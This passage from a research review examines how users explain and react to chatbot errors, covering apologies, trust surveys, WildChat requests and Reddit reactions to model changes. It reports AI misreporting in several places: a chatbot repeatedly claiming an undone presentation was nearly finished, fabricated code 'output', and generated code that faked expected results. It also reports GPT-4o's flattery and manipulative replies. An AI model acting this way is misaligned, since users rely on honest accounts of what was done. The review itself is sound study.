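Even for the biased suggestion, fewer than a third of participants named one of these causes. Most wrote about how serious the mistake was or what they would do next. In the interviews by Rapp and colleagues, people had to explain what they had seen, but without being asked to explain, many people may not wonder why a chatbot went wrong.

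When participants named a cause, it fit the mistake. A wrong time looks like the result of missing information, and the user may be partly responsible if the problem is the time zone. A sexist suggestion looks like something that came from people, through the code or the data. Participants often explained it by treating the chatbot as a program, and one wrote of "blatant sexism in its programming".

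The invented reference differs from the other failures. Hardly anyone blamed Alice for it, and the researchers report no percentages for programming, training data or missing knowledge as explanations. A fifth of participants accepted that AI can make mistakes, which limits what they expect of it but doesn't explain this error. One participant called it "a bizarre and difficult mistake to make". An invented reference, like an invented book title, would be especially puzzling to someone who pictures the chatbot as a machine.

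These shares are rough because they seem to be based on all of the roughly 195 people recruited, not the 162 who remained after the researchers removed pilot participants and poor responses. The apologies may also have suggested some of the answers. Participants gave their reactions after each conversation, and one apology for the biased suggestion blamed the chatbot's training data, so anyone who gave that explanation may have been repeating it.

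Some people expected the chatbot to learn from its mistake (10 percent when it gave the wrong time and 14 percent when it invented a reference). One thought the wrong time "should be enough for the AI to learn". But a correction during a chat doesn't change the model's weights, so the same mistake could return in the next conversation unless the product stores the correction.

Earlier experiments on generalization found that wrong answers change people's expectations more than right ones do. Here, the type of wrong answer also mattered. People were more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after it gave the wrong time than after it made the biased suggestion or invented the reference. The type of error made no reliable difference to how angry they would be or whether they would stop using the chatbot.

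### What a preferred apology says about belief

Ashktorab and colleagues wrote three apologies for each mistake. The rote one said only "I'm sorry", the explanatory one added a cause, and the empathic one focused on the harm to Alice. For all three mistakes, participants compared every pair of apologies and chose the better one in each pair.

To turn these choices into a ranking, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each apology a score *s* such that

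P(people prefer apology *i* to apology *j*) = e^(*s*ᵢ) / (e^(*s*ᵢ) + e^(*s*ⱼ)).

Two apologies with equal scores would each win half the time, and one that scored a point higher than another would win about 73 percent of the time. Overall, people preferred the explanatory apology, then the empathic one, then the rote one. The order was the same when the error was a wrong time. People preferred the empathic apology when the error was a biased suggestion, and had no significant preference when it was an invented reference.

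People who thought chatbots *less* capable of things like thinking, planning and understanding feelings were more likely to choose the empathic apology. The odds of choosing it fell by about 13 percent with each extra point on the seven-point scale for these capacities. The results therefore don't support the idea that people who want sympathy see the chatbot as a communicator, while those who want an explanation see it as a machine.

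Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that people who see no mind in a chatbot value social warmth more because it makes up for what is missing. That is possible, but the result could easily be chance (p = 0.024). The researchers tested eight characteristics against three kinds of apology, and about one in 20 such tests will come out below 0.05 when there is no real effect. A stronger result was that people who enjoy small talk with chatbots tended to prefer the empathic apology (p = 0.002). This looks like a matter of taste, since a person can like a warm manner in a chatbot, as in a recorded announcement, without any belief about what produces it.

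The participants' statements are better evidence of what they believed. When they explained their ratings of how human-like chatbots are, about two-thirds stressed that chatbots lack emotions, consciousness or a will of their own. When asked whether chatbots are responsible for what they do, 39 percent said that a chatbot is only code, and 31 percent pointed to the people who make or use it. The same participants still clearly preferred some apologies to others for two of the three mistakes, so people can prefer one apology to another without believing that the chatbot is sorry.

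Among participants who rejected an explanatory apology, 12 percent said that it made excuses or shifted the blame. This criticism makes sense only if someone could have accepted the blame instead. That could be the chatbot, but it could equally be the company, which some participants distinguished from both the code and the programmers.

Apologies may affect users' behaviour more than their beliefs. In conversation logs from 36 students, Ammari and colleagues found that an apology from ChatGPT was the strongest positive predictor of greater use the following week. They think students find it rewarding when the chatbot admits a failure and repairs it. But an apology often follows a complaint, and students who complain may already be more committed than those who give up.

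### Replies that seem to have a motive

Users have little reason to suspect a plan behind a meaningless reply, because it benefits nobody. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied replies that do appear to benefit someone. They showed 34 people aged 18 to 29 eleven pairs of scripted replies, one manipulative and one neutral in each pair. Most of the replies were based on real incidents. For example, a user asks which colour of light helps with sleep, and the manipulative reply adds a list of lamps to buy.

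When a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 of the 34 participants blamed the company, eight the model and two the user. When it made up academic references, 13 of the same 34 blamed the model, 11 the company and two the user. Made-up references look more like a flaw in the system than a false licence, which looks like somebody's decision. How people explain a failure therefore depends on the kind of failure as well as on the person, which a study with only one kind of failure can't show.

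Users can blame the model without believing that it has intentions. One participant who blamed it thought that it "might have bias", and another said that responding to input was simply its nature.

Shi and colleagues found three kinds of explanation across the interviews. Some participants thought the chatbot was trying to persuade them. Others insisted it was only predicting text. A third group said it had no inner life, yet described its replies in terms of care, desire or disappointment. The researchers don't report how many people gave each explanation, so we can't tell from the study which is most common.

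One computer science student combined two of them when he said the model was "hallucinating... making things up to look authoritative". He knew the technical term for the failure but still gave the model a motive. He may have been speaking loosely, but his remark is another reason to doubt that knowing the term is what keeps people from seeing a failure as deliberate.

Shi and colleagues suggest that people who attribute persuasive intent to a chatbot may lower their defences, as they might with a human. Their interviews offer evidence both for and against this, and the difference seems to depend on whether the intent looks friendly. In one scenario, a user announces that they have stopped taking their medication, and the chatbot responds with effusive praise. A participant found this "heart-warming", but after reading the neutral reply, which recommended talking to a professional, she felt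 "deceived by the first answer". Like the people who went from a polite ChatGPT to a hostile one, she seems to have still seen the chatbot as a communicator but attributed a different motive to it.

Seeing a chatbot as a machine can also mislead users. One participant called a possibly biased suggestion "objective fact" that left no room for manipulation. A person who thinks this way may stay calm when a chatbot produces nonsense, but may also fail to notice when a reply favours a product or a political party.

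The study probably overstates how suspicious people are in practice. For every pair of replies, the interviewer asked whether anything felt manipulative or deceptive, which few people ask themselves while chatting, and participants could compare the manipulative reply with a neutral one. Most participants were students, many of them in computing or design, and none had asked the chatbot for help with a problem of their own. Those who rated their understanding of LLMs highly were not clearly better at spotting the manipulative replies.

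## Failures remembered from everyday use

People in the staged experiments had little to lose when a chatbot went wrong. In ordinary use, someone can lose a night's work to an error, but researchers learn about it only if the user noticed it, remembers it and agrees to talk. Several studies have collected users' accounts of such errors. These accounts are less exact than the experiments because researchers usually have only the user's description of what the chatbot wrote, but they include what the user did next.

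These studies often merge what a person believes the system is, how far they trust its answers, and whether they keep using it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) follows older research on automation in defining trust as an attitude and reliance as a choice about behaviour. Use is broader than reliance, since someone can ask a chatbot questions all day and still check every answer.

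### How much trust people lost

In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany or Switzerland, between December 2024 and January 2025. The questions were mostly open-ended and used ChatGPT as the example. Of the 187 people who had used an LLM, 68 percent remembered encountering a hallucination, 18 percent said they had not, and 14 percent were unsure.

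Trust was unchanged for 49 percent, slightly lower for 20 percent and much lower for 31 percent. Ryser and colleagues conclude that hallucinations don't lead to a general loss of trust, which is generous given that 51 percent reported losing some. The figures also appear to include people who didn't remember any hallucination. If all of them answered "unchanged", only about 25 percent of the people who did remember one reported no change in trust. If none of them answered that way, the share was about 72 percent.

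Many respondents did not report a single level of trust. One trusted ChatGPT "100%" when it was fine for the answer to be wrong, but only "70-80%" when it had to be correct. This makes more sense as a rule about when to rely on an answer than as an estimate of accuracy, because ChatGPT doesn't get worse when the user has more to lose. A user's opinion of ChatGPT can stay the same while their behaviour changes with the task. By the threshold that Vafa and colleagues used, someone who thinks ChatGPT is right 75 percent of the time, whatever the task, should accept its answer if a wrong one would do less than three times as much harm as a right one would do good, and check it otherwise.

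Stakes are only part of the explanation, though. Another respondent relied on ChatGPT for everyday questions and purchases but would never trust it with important and complex ones, especially on unfamiliar subjects. Important questions are often harder, so trusting it less with them may partly be a sensible guess about its accuracy.

Some people lost trust only while filling in the survey, which included an example of a hallucination. One wrote that now "every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". Another, who had used ChatGPT to summarise a lot of texts, wondered whether to stop using it. Nothing new had gone wrong for either of them, but they had learned that a fluent answer could be false and couldn't tell which of their old answers were, so they doubted them all. Unlike the novices who came to see a nonsensical ChatGPT as "alien", they didn't describe the chatbot as a different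 kind of thing. Most respondents (82 percent) already knew about hallucinations and had less reason to be surprised.

The researchers acknowledge that the example affected some answers, but they don't say how many of the 31 percent reacted this way.

### Which errors people noticed, and whom they blamed

For *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in the UK and the US who had said in a screening survey that it had given them misleading answers. They then interviewed 12 of them in January and February 2024. The paper calls such answers "deceptive" without implying that ChatGPT intended to deceive anyone.

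Respondents picked the kinds of misleading answer they had met from a list.

| Kind of answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Too simple | 54% |
| Outdated | 47% |
| Factually inaccurate | 40% |
| Misleading in what it implied | 27% |
| Made up | 16% |

This order probably reflects what people notice as much as what ChatGPT got wrong. Readers can often see that an answer is too simple, but an invented name looks like a real one. Answers that were partly right troubled interviewees most. A marketing manager, for example, asked for current thought leaders in her industry and got a list that mixed real people with invented ones.

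Half of the survey respondents held ChatGPT's designers responsible for misleading answers, 21 percent held ChatGPT itself responsible, and 10 percent blamed users. Nine of the 12 interviewees stressed that ChatGPT has no consciousness and so can't deceive on purpose. A robotics engineer said it hadn't lied to him: "I take it as incompetence." Only one interviewee, a civil servant, held ChatGPT solely responsible, because he dealt "directly with ChatGPT" and hadn't thought about anyone else who might be involved. This looks like source orientation, and he could have blamed ChatGPT without believing that it has a mind.

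A chef blamed herself rather than ChatGPT, saying there was "nothing wrong with the machine" and that she didn't know enough to get the most out of it. She was also the only interviewee who thought that all of ChatGPT's information came from what users typed in. Zhan and colleagues don't connect the two remarks, but anyone who thinks the information comes from users has a good reason to blame users for bad answers.

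Only six of the 12 offered any explanation of why ChatGPT gives misleading answers. The others just found it strange. An error can evidently change how someone uses a chatbot without giving them a new idea of how it works.

### Why caution and trust can both grow

After receiving misleading answers, 54 percent of the survey respondents went on using ChatGPT as before, 39 percent cut back and 7 percent stopped. The researchers asked about both trust and use in the interviews, and the answers suggest that the people who cut back were not always the ones who had lost trust.

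Eight interviewees used ChatGPT less for the task that had gone wrong, but only four of the eight said their trust had fallen. The chef and a professor of music theory trusted it about as much as before. A university lecturer and the robotics engineer trusted it more.

The lecturer's initially low opinion of ChatGPT improved as she discovered its advantages. She began checking its answers only after she first caught a mistake, and she found it poor at logic and mathematics. These reactions are consistent because she trusted ChatGPT overall but used it less for particular tasks. Someone who learns that a chatbot writes good emails but does arithmetic badly has reason both to think better of it and to stop using it for arithmetic.

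In the survey, people who checked every answer tended to cut back on using ChatGPT, while those who checked sometimes tended to keep using it. Zhan and colleagues point out that someone who checks everything on Google might as well start there. Checking every answer may therefore make ChatGPT less worthwhile, but people who were already losing trust in it would also check more.

People who said they knew a lot about LLMs were also more likely to carry on. This is weak evidence that understanding protects people from overreacting. The result (p = 0.006) narrowly misses the researchers' significance threshold of 0.005, and many interviewees could not accurately explain how ChatGPT works, regardless of how much they said they knew.

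### The presentation that never arrived

The failures in these surveys were mostly small. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also describes some expensive ones. The team, from Google and the research firm Gemic, studied 51 daily chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025. Participants recorded short videos about notable experiences, then gave interviews of about two hours in their homes or offices.

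Rhonda, a business owner in her thirties, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors on a short deadline. It agreed, and when she asked about progress, it told her several times that the work was nearly finished. Ten hours before the meeting, she still had no presentation and had to make one herself. She wrote to the chatbot, "I just cannot do this with you right now," but she kept using it afterward.

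The paper doesn't explain what went wrong technically, but a chatbot can report that a job is nearly finished when no job is under way. Unless the product can run tasks in the background, the model generates text only in response to a message, and "almost done" is a likely reply to a question about progress. Rhonda took the reply as a promise, which makes sense if one thinks of the chatbot as a communicator. If she had known that the model generates text token by token, she might have asked to see the first slide.

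Rhonda explained that one error mattered less than everything else the chatbot had done for her. It had helped her recognise the signs of spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult, and she felt that she had gone from fulfilling 60 percent of her potential to over 80 percent. That help gave her a reason to ask the chatbot for advice again, but not to expect it to produce slides. The researchers don't report whether she ever gave it another deadline. Her case shows that someone can keep using a chatbot after a serious failure, but we don't know how the failure affected her trust in it or her idea of what it was.

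Beacock and colleagues found similar reasoning in many participants who felt that chatbots had made them more capable. Dagmar, a lawyer in Berlin, used chatbots to translate in her practice even though she found their mistakes hard to spot because they can present them "in such a believable way". The researchers argue that theories of trust can't explain such behaviour, because people are judging how the chatbot makes them feel about their own abilities rather than how reliable it is.

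The interviews don't quite support that. Teddy, a salesman, said he would accept a small chance of error if the consequences were minor. He was weighing reliability against the stakes, much like the survey respondent who trusted ChatGPT less when the answer had to be correct. Feeling more capable adds to the benefits of using a chatbot, but it doesn't mean users have stopped caring about accuracy. People can also use chatbots often without that feeling. Isaac, who worked in the semiconductor industry in Singapore, often used AI to look things up but didn't report feeling more capable.

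Participants also differed in what they blamed for a failure. When ChatGPT got "stuck in a groove", Teddy switched to DeepSeek, which solved the problem immediately. Lila kept revising work emails with ChatGPT, made no progress, and then berated herself for wasting time. She believed that anything ChatGPT wrote was far better than what she could write herself. Because she blamed herself, a bad experience could lower her trust in herself without reducing her trust in ChatGPT.

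### A formula that people thank

Some people keep using a chatbot because they feel they have to. For *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students at a US university between May and September 2025. All but one used LLMs, although 35 reported hallucinations and 25 described losing trust in them.

The researchers describe a three-step cycle that starts again with each new failure. The failure makes the student aware of a risk, the student acts to contain it, such as by checking references elsewhere, and then the student justifies the remaining risk. Thirty-three students justified their use by keeping it to suitable tasks, 29 pointed to the time it saved, and 17 to the demands of their institution.

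Twenty-two students limited the risk partly by no longer using LLMs for particular tasks. One stopped using them to find research papers because they kept producing "fake responses", and sorting through these could take longer than an ordinary search. The student still used LLMs for other work.

Twenty of the 36 also switched between treating the system as a tool and as a human-like partner. A PhD student called it "just a mathematical framework that gives me words based on probabilities" and said it couldn't be trusted. In the same interview, the student referred to it as "he", described thanking it, and felt bad about having been rude to it. Another student, frustrated by repeated coding errors, had pleaded with the chatbot to stop, but told the interviewer that it isn't human and has no consciousness.

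Viana and colleagues interpret this switching as a way to keep relying on a flawed system. Thinking of it as a tool, they suggest, keeps expectations realistic, while treating it as a partner makes repeated corrections easier to bear and mistakes easier to forgive. They even say that holding these contradictory ideas is what makes continued use possible.

The interviews are good evidence that people switch between the two views, since the same person often expressed both within minutes. They are weaker evidence that people switch for a purpose. The PhD student said, "I still feel like I have to respect it", which sounds more like an ingrained habit than a strategy. Switching could also be the kind of shift in attention that Guzman suggested for Siri users. It can't be essential to continued use, because the researchers recorded no switching in at least 15 students who kept using LLMs.

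One student defended ChatGPT as a legitimate aid for a qualifying paper by comparing it, in the methods section, to a calculator or statistics software. Some professors resisted, and one who rejected the method left the examining board. The student made the comparison to persuade a committee, so it is weak evidence of what the student privately believed about ChatGPT.

### Belief, trust and use can come apart

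In each of these cases, at least one of the three changed or stayed put without the others following.

| Person | Idea of the system | Trust in its answers | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD student (Viana and colleagues) | Switched between a formula and someone to thank | Low throughout | Continued |
| Robotics engineer (Zhan and colleagues) | Incompetent, not dishonest | Rose | Fell for one task |
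| Survey respondent (Ryser and colleagues) | Not reported | Fell a little | Unchanged |

The survey respondent said that hallucinations "made me a bit suspicious", but didn't use ChatGPT any less. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) describes a student with an even wider gap between trust and use, who knew that AI "hallucinates and makes mistakes" but used it "way more than I probably should" because it was private and nobody would judge the questions. Better accuracy might raise this student's trust, but the student didn't use AI for its accuracy.

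People can also use a chatbot less for reasons other than distrust. A PhD student in Viana and colleagues' study had relied on ChatGPT for statistical programming. One day a graph stayed the same whatever data went into it, and the student found that the code contained a function that simply generated the expected result. By then the student had also forgotten how to set up a basic table of data. The student had once turned to ChatGPT first but now used it only as a last resort, partly because of the false results and partly because the student was losing skills the job required, which would have happened even if the code had been correct.

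People's ideas of what the system is are the least documented of the three. Ryser and colleagues report how much trust people lost but very little about what they thought ChatGPT was. An exception is a respondent whose idea of the system supported both their trust and their decision not to check answers. They trusted "that the information was taken from valid Google sources". If more respondents had described where they thought answers came from, the survey could have shown whether a hallucination weakens that belief.

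### What people misremember

People who say their trust has fallen have to remember how much trust they had before. Someone who is cautious today may exaggerate how naive they used to be or insist that they were never fooled.

Sal, an American medical student in Beacock and colleagues' study, asked a chatbot for investing advice. It made up a key figure, and he didn't notice until many messages later. When he demanded to know how it would avoid doing this again, it replied with a fire emoji. He told the researchers, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place." Yet he had carried on for some time as though the figure were right. He may have expected errors all along, or he may have found it more comfortable to say he never trusted the chatbot than to admit it had fooled him.

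Users' accounts of checking answers are open to the same doubt. In Ryser and colleagues' survey, 38 percent said they always verified ChatGPT's answers and 51 percent said they did so selectively. Yet some who claimed to check everything also admitted accepting its summaries uncritically. The researchers cite a 2025 index from the consulting firm EY, in which only 27 percent of people in Germany verified AI-generated content.

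Records of conversations can't settle the matter either. Biswas and Lin found that users visibly questioned or disputed 28.7 percent of the checkable chatbot answers they went on to engage with, but a user who looks something up on Google instead leaves no trace in the conversation.

### Errors that nobody noticed

These accounts include only errors that users noticed. Among the people in Ryser and colleagues' survey who remembered a hallucination, 58 percent said they had recognized it by its poor quality. They could not have recognized a well-written, consistent false answer that way. Many such answers probably go unnoticed, since Steyvers and colleagues found that people were only slightly better than chance at telling an LLM's right answers from its wrong ones.

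In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), people with little experience designing charts made some with ChatGPT. The charts contained an average of 2.4 design flaws, but participants still rated their satisfaction at 3.93 out of 5, and several praised the clarity of charts whose flaws they had missed.

This can happen even to a careful person. Of the 12 people Zhan and colleagues interviewed, only one, a solicitor, said he checked almost every response in detail. But when ChatGPT told him about something unfamiliar, he felt "incompetent" to judge it and said he would take the answer as the truth. His checks would therefore tend to catch errors in the subjects he knew best, where he needed ChatGPT least. Someone in his position could honestly report few failures and stable trust, even if he had missed errors in less familiar subjects.

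### People who gave up

The studies also miss most of the people who quit. Zhan and colleagues surveyed only people who had used ChatGPT in the past six months, which excluded anyone who had stopped earlier. Seven percent of respondents, about 16 people, said they had stopped, but the true share is probably higher.

The problem is worse for Beacock and colleagues, who recruited daily users. Suppose 100 daily users each suffer a failure like Rhonda's, and 40 of them give up. Researchers who look for daily users a few months later will find only the other 60, who all decided the benefits outweighed the error. The finding that errors didn't change use is therefore partly a result of whom the researchers asked. Beacock and colleagues describe their sample as leading-edge adopters and don't claim it represents users in general.

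Five people in Ryser and colleagues' survey had never used an LLM, so they can't stand in for people who quit. Their reasons for not using one included distrust and a wish to think for themselves. *Examining discontinuance of AI-mediated informal digital learning of English* (2026) separates non-users from people who stop, suspend or reduce their use of a technology, because only people who have tried it can compare it with what they expected. It also notes that people who use AI to learn English in their own time can drop it quietly, since no teacher or exam requires them to continue. Viana and colleagues' students felt much less free to quit, which may be why 22 of them stopped using LLMs for some tasks but only one used no LLM at all.

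Asking current users whether they would quit doesn't show whether they will. *Psychological Mechanisms of Generative AI Discontinuance Intention among Chinese K-12 Teachers* (2026) found that hallucinations were linked to anxiety about AI and, through it, to a stronger intention to stop using AI, but it didn't measure whether teachers stopped. In March 2025 interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), a 17-year-old imagined a chatbot giving a wrong answer that it had labelled as high-confidence. "I'll be very mad," he said. "And I would probably not use AI again." Most of the people who told Zhan and colleagues about real misleading answers were still using ChatGPT, though those answers had no such label.

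Studies that follow new users over time would include people who quit only if the researchers also contacted them after they stopped. Public complaints, such as those from users angry about a product update, come from a few people who are quitting, but not from those who stop opening the app without posting about it.

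## Conversation logs and public posts: beliefs seen in real use

Conversation logs and public posts show what people wrote at the time, to a chatbot or to other users. Unlike interviews and surveys, they don't depend on what people remember and are willing to tell a researcher. But the researcher has to work out what people believe from the text alone.

### What a request reveals

Suppose someone pastes a program into a chatbot that can only read and write text, and asks it to run the program and report the output. The request suggests that the person mistakenly believes the chatbot can run programs. But the person may instead be testing what the chatbot will do, or may know that it can't run anything and want a prediction of the output.

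*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) looked for such requests in WildChat. This public dataset contains over a million conversations between anonymous users and a free chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, recorded between April 2023 and May 2024. WildChat suits this purpose because the chatbot's limits are known. It had no web search, couldn't run code, handled only text, and kept nothing from one conversation to the next.

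The sample was 500 conversations drawn at random from 11,418 English-language conversations containing Python code. Two researchers read 250 each and flagged requests that suggested a mistaken expectation. They then reviewed each other's flags, and a third researcher settled the remaining disagreements. Ninety-two conversations turned out not to be in English or not to involve Python, and 50 of the other 408 contained a likely misconception. The table shows the most common kinds, and one conversation can count towards several.

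| What the request seemed to assume | Conversations |
|---|---|
| The chatbot can open web pages or knows their contents | 20 |
| It can find errors that appear only when a program runs | 14 |
| It can evaluate algebra | 7 |
| It can run code | 4 |
| It remembers an earlier conversation | 4 |
| It can produce something other than text | 3 |
| It can use the person's own computer | 3 |

One user supplied a link to a data file and asked for a line plot of one column. Another wanted a weather chart for the port of Genoa on a particular day. A third received a program and replied, "make the code run and check for input 5".

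Even the researchers often disagreed about what a request revealed. Someone who writes "Remove all errors from this program" may think the chatbot can run the program, or may be asking for careful work. When three more members of the team labelled 29 of the conversations, their agreement with the original labels was between 0.43 and 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.67 is the usual minimum for moderate agreement. The three tended to apply the label only in clear-cut cases.

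We therefore can't tell from the 50 conversations how many users were mistaken. Some of those users may have known better, and others held mistaken beliefs that never showed. A person who thinks the chatbot looks up every answer online, but only asks it how to sort a list, leaves no evidence of that belief. O'Brien and colleagues found little sign of misconceptions about LLMs themselves, as opposed to a product's features, but they point out that misconceptions about LLMs are less likely to show up in the wording of a prompt.

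The chatbot's replies could also make the mistake hard to notice. When one user asked for the value of an exponential, the chatbot wrote a short program and a line that looked like the program's output, beginning 2.117, but no program had run. If the user meant *e* to the power 0.75, the number was right, so they had no reason to suspect that the chatbot had generated the "output" as text too.

### When a mistaken belief comes true

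OpenAI gave GPT-4 a tool for running Python in 2023, first as an option for paying subscribers and later by default. So during the period WildChat covers, asking the chatbot to run code could be a mistake on the free research site but reasonable in ChatGPT.

Many chatbots can now search the web, run code and draw charts. Someone who wrongly believed in 2023 that chatbots could run code, and still believes it, is now right about many of them. A survey would record this as an improvement in public understanding, although the person has learned nothing. Conversely, someone who learned in 2023 that a chatbot couldn't open a link may still be pasting in whole articles.

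Such a belief can also be true of one product and false of another at the same time, since a company may switch off web search in the chatbot its staff use. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that interfaces show which common features are missing as well as which are present. Users can't reliably find out which features a chatbot has by asking it, because it may give a false answer.

### Three years of posts about ChatGPT

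In addition to the requests recorded in chatbot logs, researchers can study what users tell one another about chatbots in forum posts. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, analysed 137,154 posts made to the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT between December 2022 and November 2025. They used a program to find recurring topics and a small OpenAI model to decide which posts belonged to each.

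| Topic or wording | Share of posts, January 2023 | Share of posts, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the word "bot" or "chatbot" | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| How LLMs represent knowledge | 3.3% | 1.3% |
| Mentions Google or Google search | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| Frustration or hatred about product updates | 2.4% | 7.8% |

The percentages are shares of posts, so the 7.8 percent in the last row is not the share of ChatGPT users, or even of forum members, who were frustrated. Most people in the data posted only once, and first-time posters wrote about half of each day's posts, so the two columns mostly describe different people.

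The rise in frustration is also less certain than the three declines. It was no longer statistically significant after Dai and colleagues corrected for testing 86 topics. Frustration also comes in bursts, reaching 12.2 percent of posts in the week after GPT-5's release, so the result of comparing two single months depends heavily on which months are chosen.

Dai and colleagues interpret the declines as a sign that ChatGPT has become an ordinary product. People post about what seems new or upsetting, and how ChatGPT works no longer seems new. The declines don't mean that people have learned how it works. In August 2025, the most common belief in the Searchlight poll was still that AI looks up its answers in a database.

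People may use the word "bot" less because they have got used to ChatGPT's name, so the decline doesn't show that fewer people think of it as a machine. Among posts that use the word, the share about the psychological effects of chatbots rose from 1 percent in January 2023 to 24 percent in November 2025.

Requests for help give a better idea of how expectations changed. Early on, 61 percent of these posts asked how to use ChatGPT or asked for guidance, but by November 2025, 26 percent did. The share reporting that something didn't work as expected grew from 17 to 32 percent, which suggests that more of the people asking for help had some idea of what ChatGPT should do.

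### How posts change after a new model comes out

In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) studied reactions to individual model releases. They collected 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums about AI, written between October 2022 and December 2025, and used an LLM to classify posts about a single model as positive, neutral or negative. They then compared equal periods before and after each release (46 days each for OpenAI).

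| Release | Change in positive posts (points) | Change in negative posts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −3.5 | +10.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | +3.1 | −4.3 |
| Claude 4 | +5.3 | −10.5 |
| Claude 4.1 | −0.5 | +6.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −8.1 | +16.0 |

These changes don't measure how good the models were. Claude 4 came out together with the general release of Claude Code, a programming tool many users liked. Posts about DeepSeek rose from 119 before the release of DeepSeek-R1 to 2,253 afterwards, and many of the newcomers complained that they couldn't reach the overloaded service. Few of them can have changed their minds about DeepSeek, because few had posted about it before.

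The researchers also found that after GPT-5 came out, the share of posts about declining performance rose by 9.3 percentage points, and the share about expecting the latest version or getting an unexpected downgrade rose by 7.4 points. These figures are less reliable than the ones in the table because an LLM proposed themes separately for each of 365 batches of posts, and the researchers checked each post only against its own batch's themes. If the LLM hadn't proposed "declining performance" for a batch, complaints about it in that batch weren't counted.

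Some users expected a hidden downgrade before anything had gone wrong. When Claude Opus 4.1 came out, one advised others to save screenshots as proof for when Anthropic quietly made it worse. Later that month, Anthropic acknowledged that a fault had reduced the model's performance for several days and said it had fixed the problem. The fault had given some users a reason to distrust that announcement, and they insisted that the problem continued and that the company was denying it.

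### Two changes to GPT-4o

In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o extremely flattering. Posts about its behaviour spread widely, and OpenAI withdrew the update. The model's name had stayed the same, so users could judge only from its replies, and those who concluded that OpenAI had changed something were right.

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default in ChatGPT. This time it announced the change, but the reaction was stronger. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that users called the new model "cold" and "soulless" under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI temporarily brought GPT-4o back for paying users.

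Users had different explanations for what had happened. Some described a downgrade, which they often thought the company was hiding. In one English-language comment in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a user complained that the new version struggled with reasoning and contradicted itself. After GPT-5.1, another user reported choosing one model and getting whichever one ChatGPT felt like using. That complaint could be accurate, because OpenAI routes some sensitive conversations to a different model.

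Others saw **a company decision** and argued that OpenAI had deliberately removed the old model's personality. Like someone with the program picture, they treated the people behind the chatbot as the source of its replies. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) analyzed Keep4o posts and found that about 15 percent were mainly about OpenAI's response and whether to trust it, roughly as many as were about experiences with GPT-4o itself. Similarly, *Technically Love* (2026) found that people in romantic relationships with chatbots often blamed shorter or shallower replies on a model update or tighter censorship.

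A third group mourned **a particular someone**. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) describes a user who called their companion Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." This is a strong form of the communicator picture, but it is partly accurate, because Rui's manner did depend on GPT-4o's weights, and another model given the same name and chat history wouldn't necessarily reproduce it.

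It is hard to say how common each explanation was. In the week after GPT-5's release, Dai and colleagues counted 1,332 complaints about the change, and at least 406 (30.5 percent) involved emotional support or attachment. The true share may be higher, but these figures don't support the view in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* that the movement was grief over an attachment rather than a rational judgment about lost capability. Lai found that users were also angry about losing a tool they depended on, and both motives appear in the Reddit posts that Rahimzadeh and colleagues studied.

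How people relate to ChatGPT may also affect whether they notice a decline in its quality. Over the three years of r/ChatGPT posts, 6.6 percent of those about companionship mentioned a recent drop in quality, compared with 1.0 percent of those about using ChatGPT for therapy. A small change in tone matters more to someone who thinks of the chatbot as a friend with a consistent personality.

Users who missed GPT-4o's warmth had noticed a real difference between it and GPT-5, even if part of what they missed was flattery. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues had an AI model play a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas in 14 conversations with each model through ChatGPT's own interface, and research assistants graded the replies. Flattery, encouragement of delusions and other harmful behaviours were about three times as frequent and intense in GPT-4o's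 replies as in GPT-5's.

### Did it really get worse?

Suspicions of hidden changes are older than GPT-4o. In the spring of 2023, many enthusiasts were convinced that GPT-4 had declined, and a popular rumour held that OpenAI had weakened it to save on computing costs. OpenAI denied this, which some users took as gaslighting, as Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) describe in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*

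Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, seemed to prove the users right. They compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on several tasks, including identifying prime numbers. In the first version of their paper, they tested that task only on numbers that were prime, and GPT-4 did far worse in June.

Narayanan and Kapoor objected that a model can score well on such a test by always answering "prime". They tried 500 numbers that were not prime, and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" while the June version almost always answered "not prime". In their view, neither version could do the task, and only the usual answer had changed. They distinguish a model's capability from its behaviour, meaning what it does in response to a particular prompt. Further training can change behaviour a great deal while leaving capabilities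 largely intact.

The revised paper tested 500 primes and 500 non-primes, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84 to 51 percent. This is compatible with the objection because Narayanan and Kapoor used harder non-primes. They excluded every number with a factor below 30, whereas Chen, Zaharia and Zou picked their non-primes at random from a range where more than half are even and so easy to spot. The March version could probably recognise easy non-primes but not hard ones, while the June version answered "not prime" to nearly everything.

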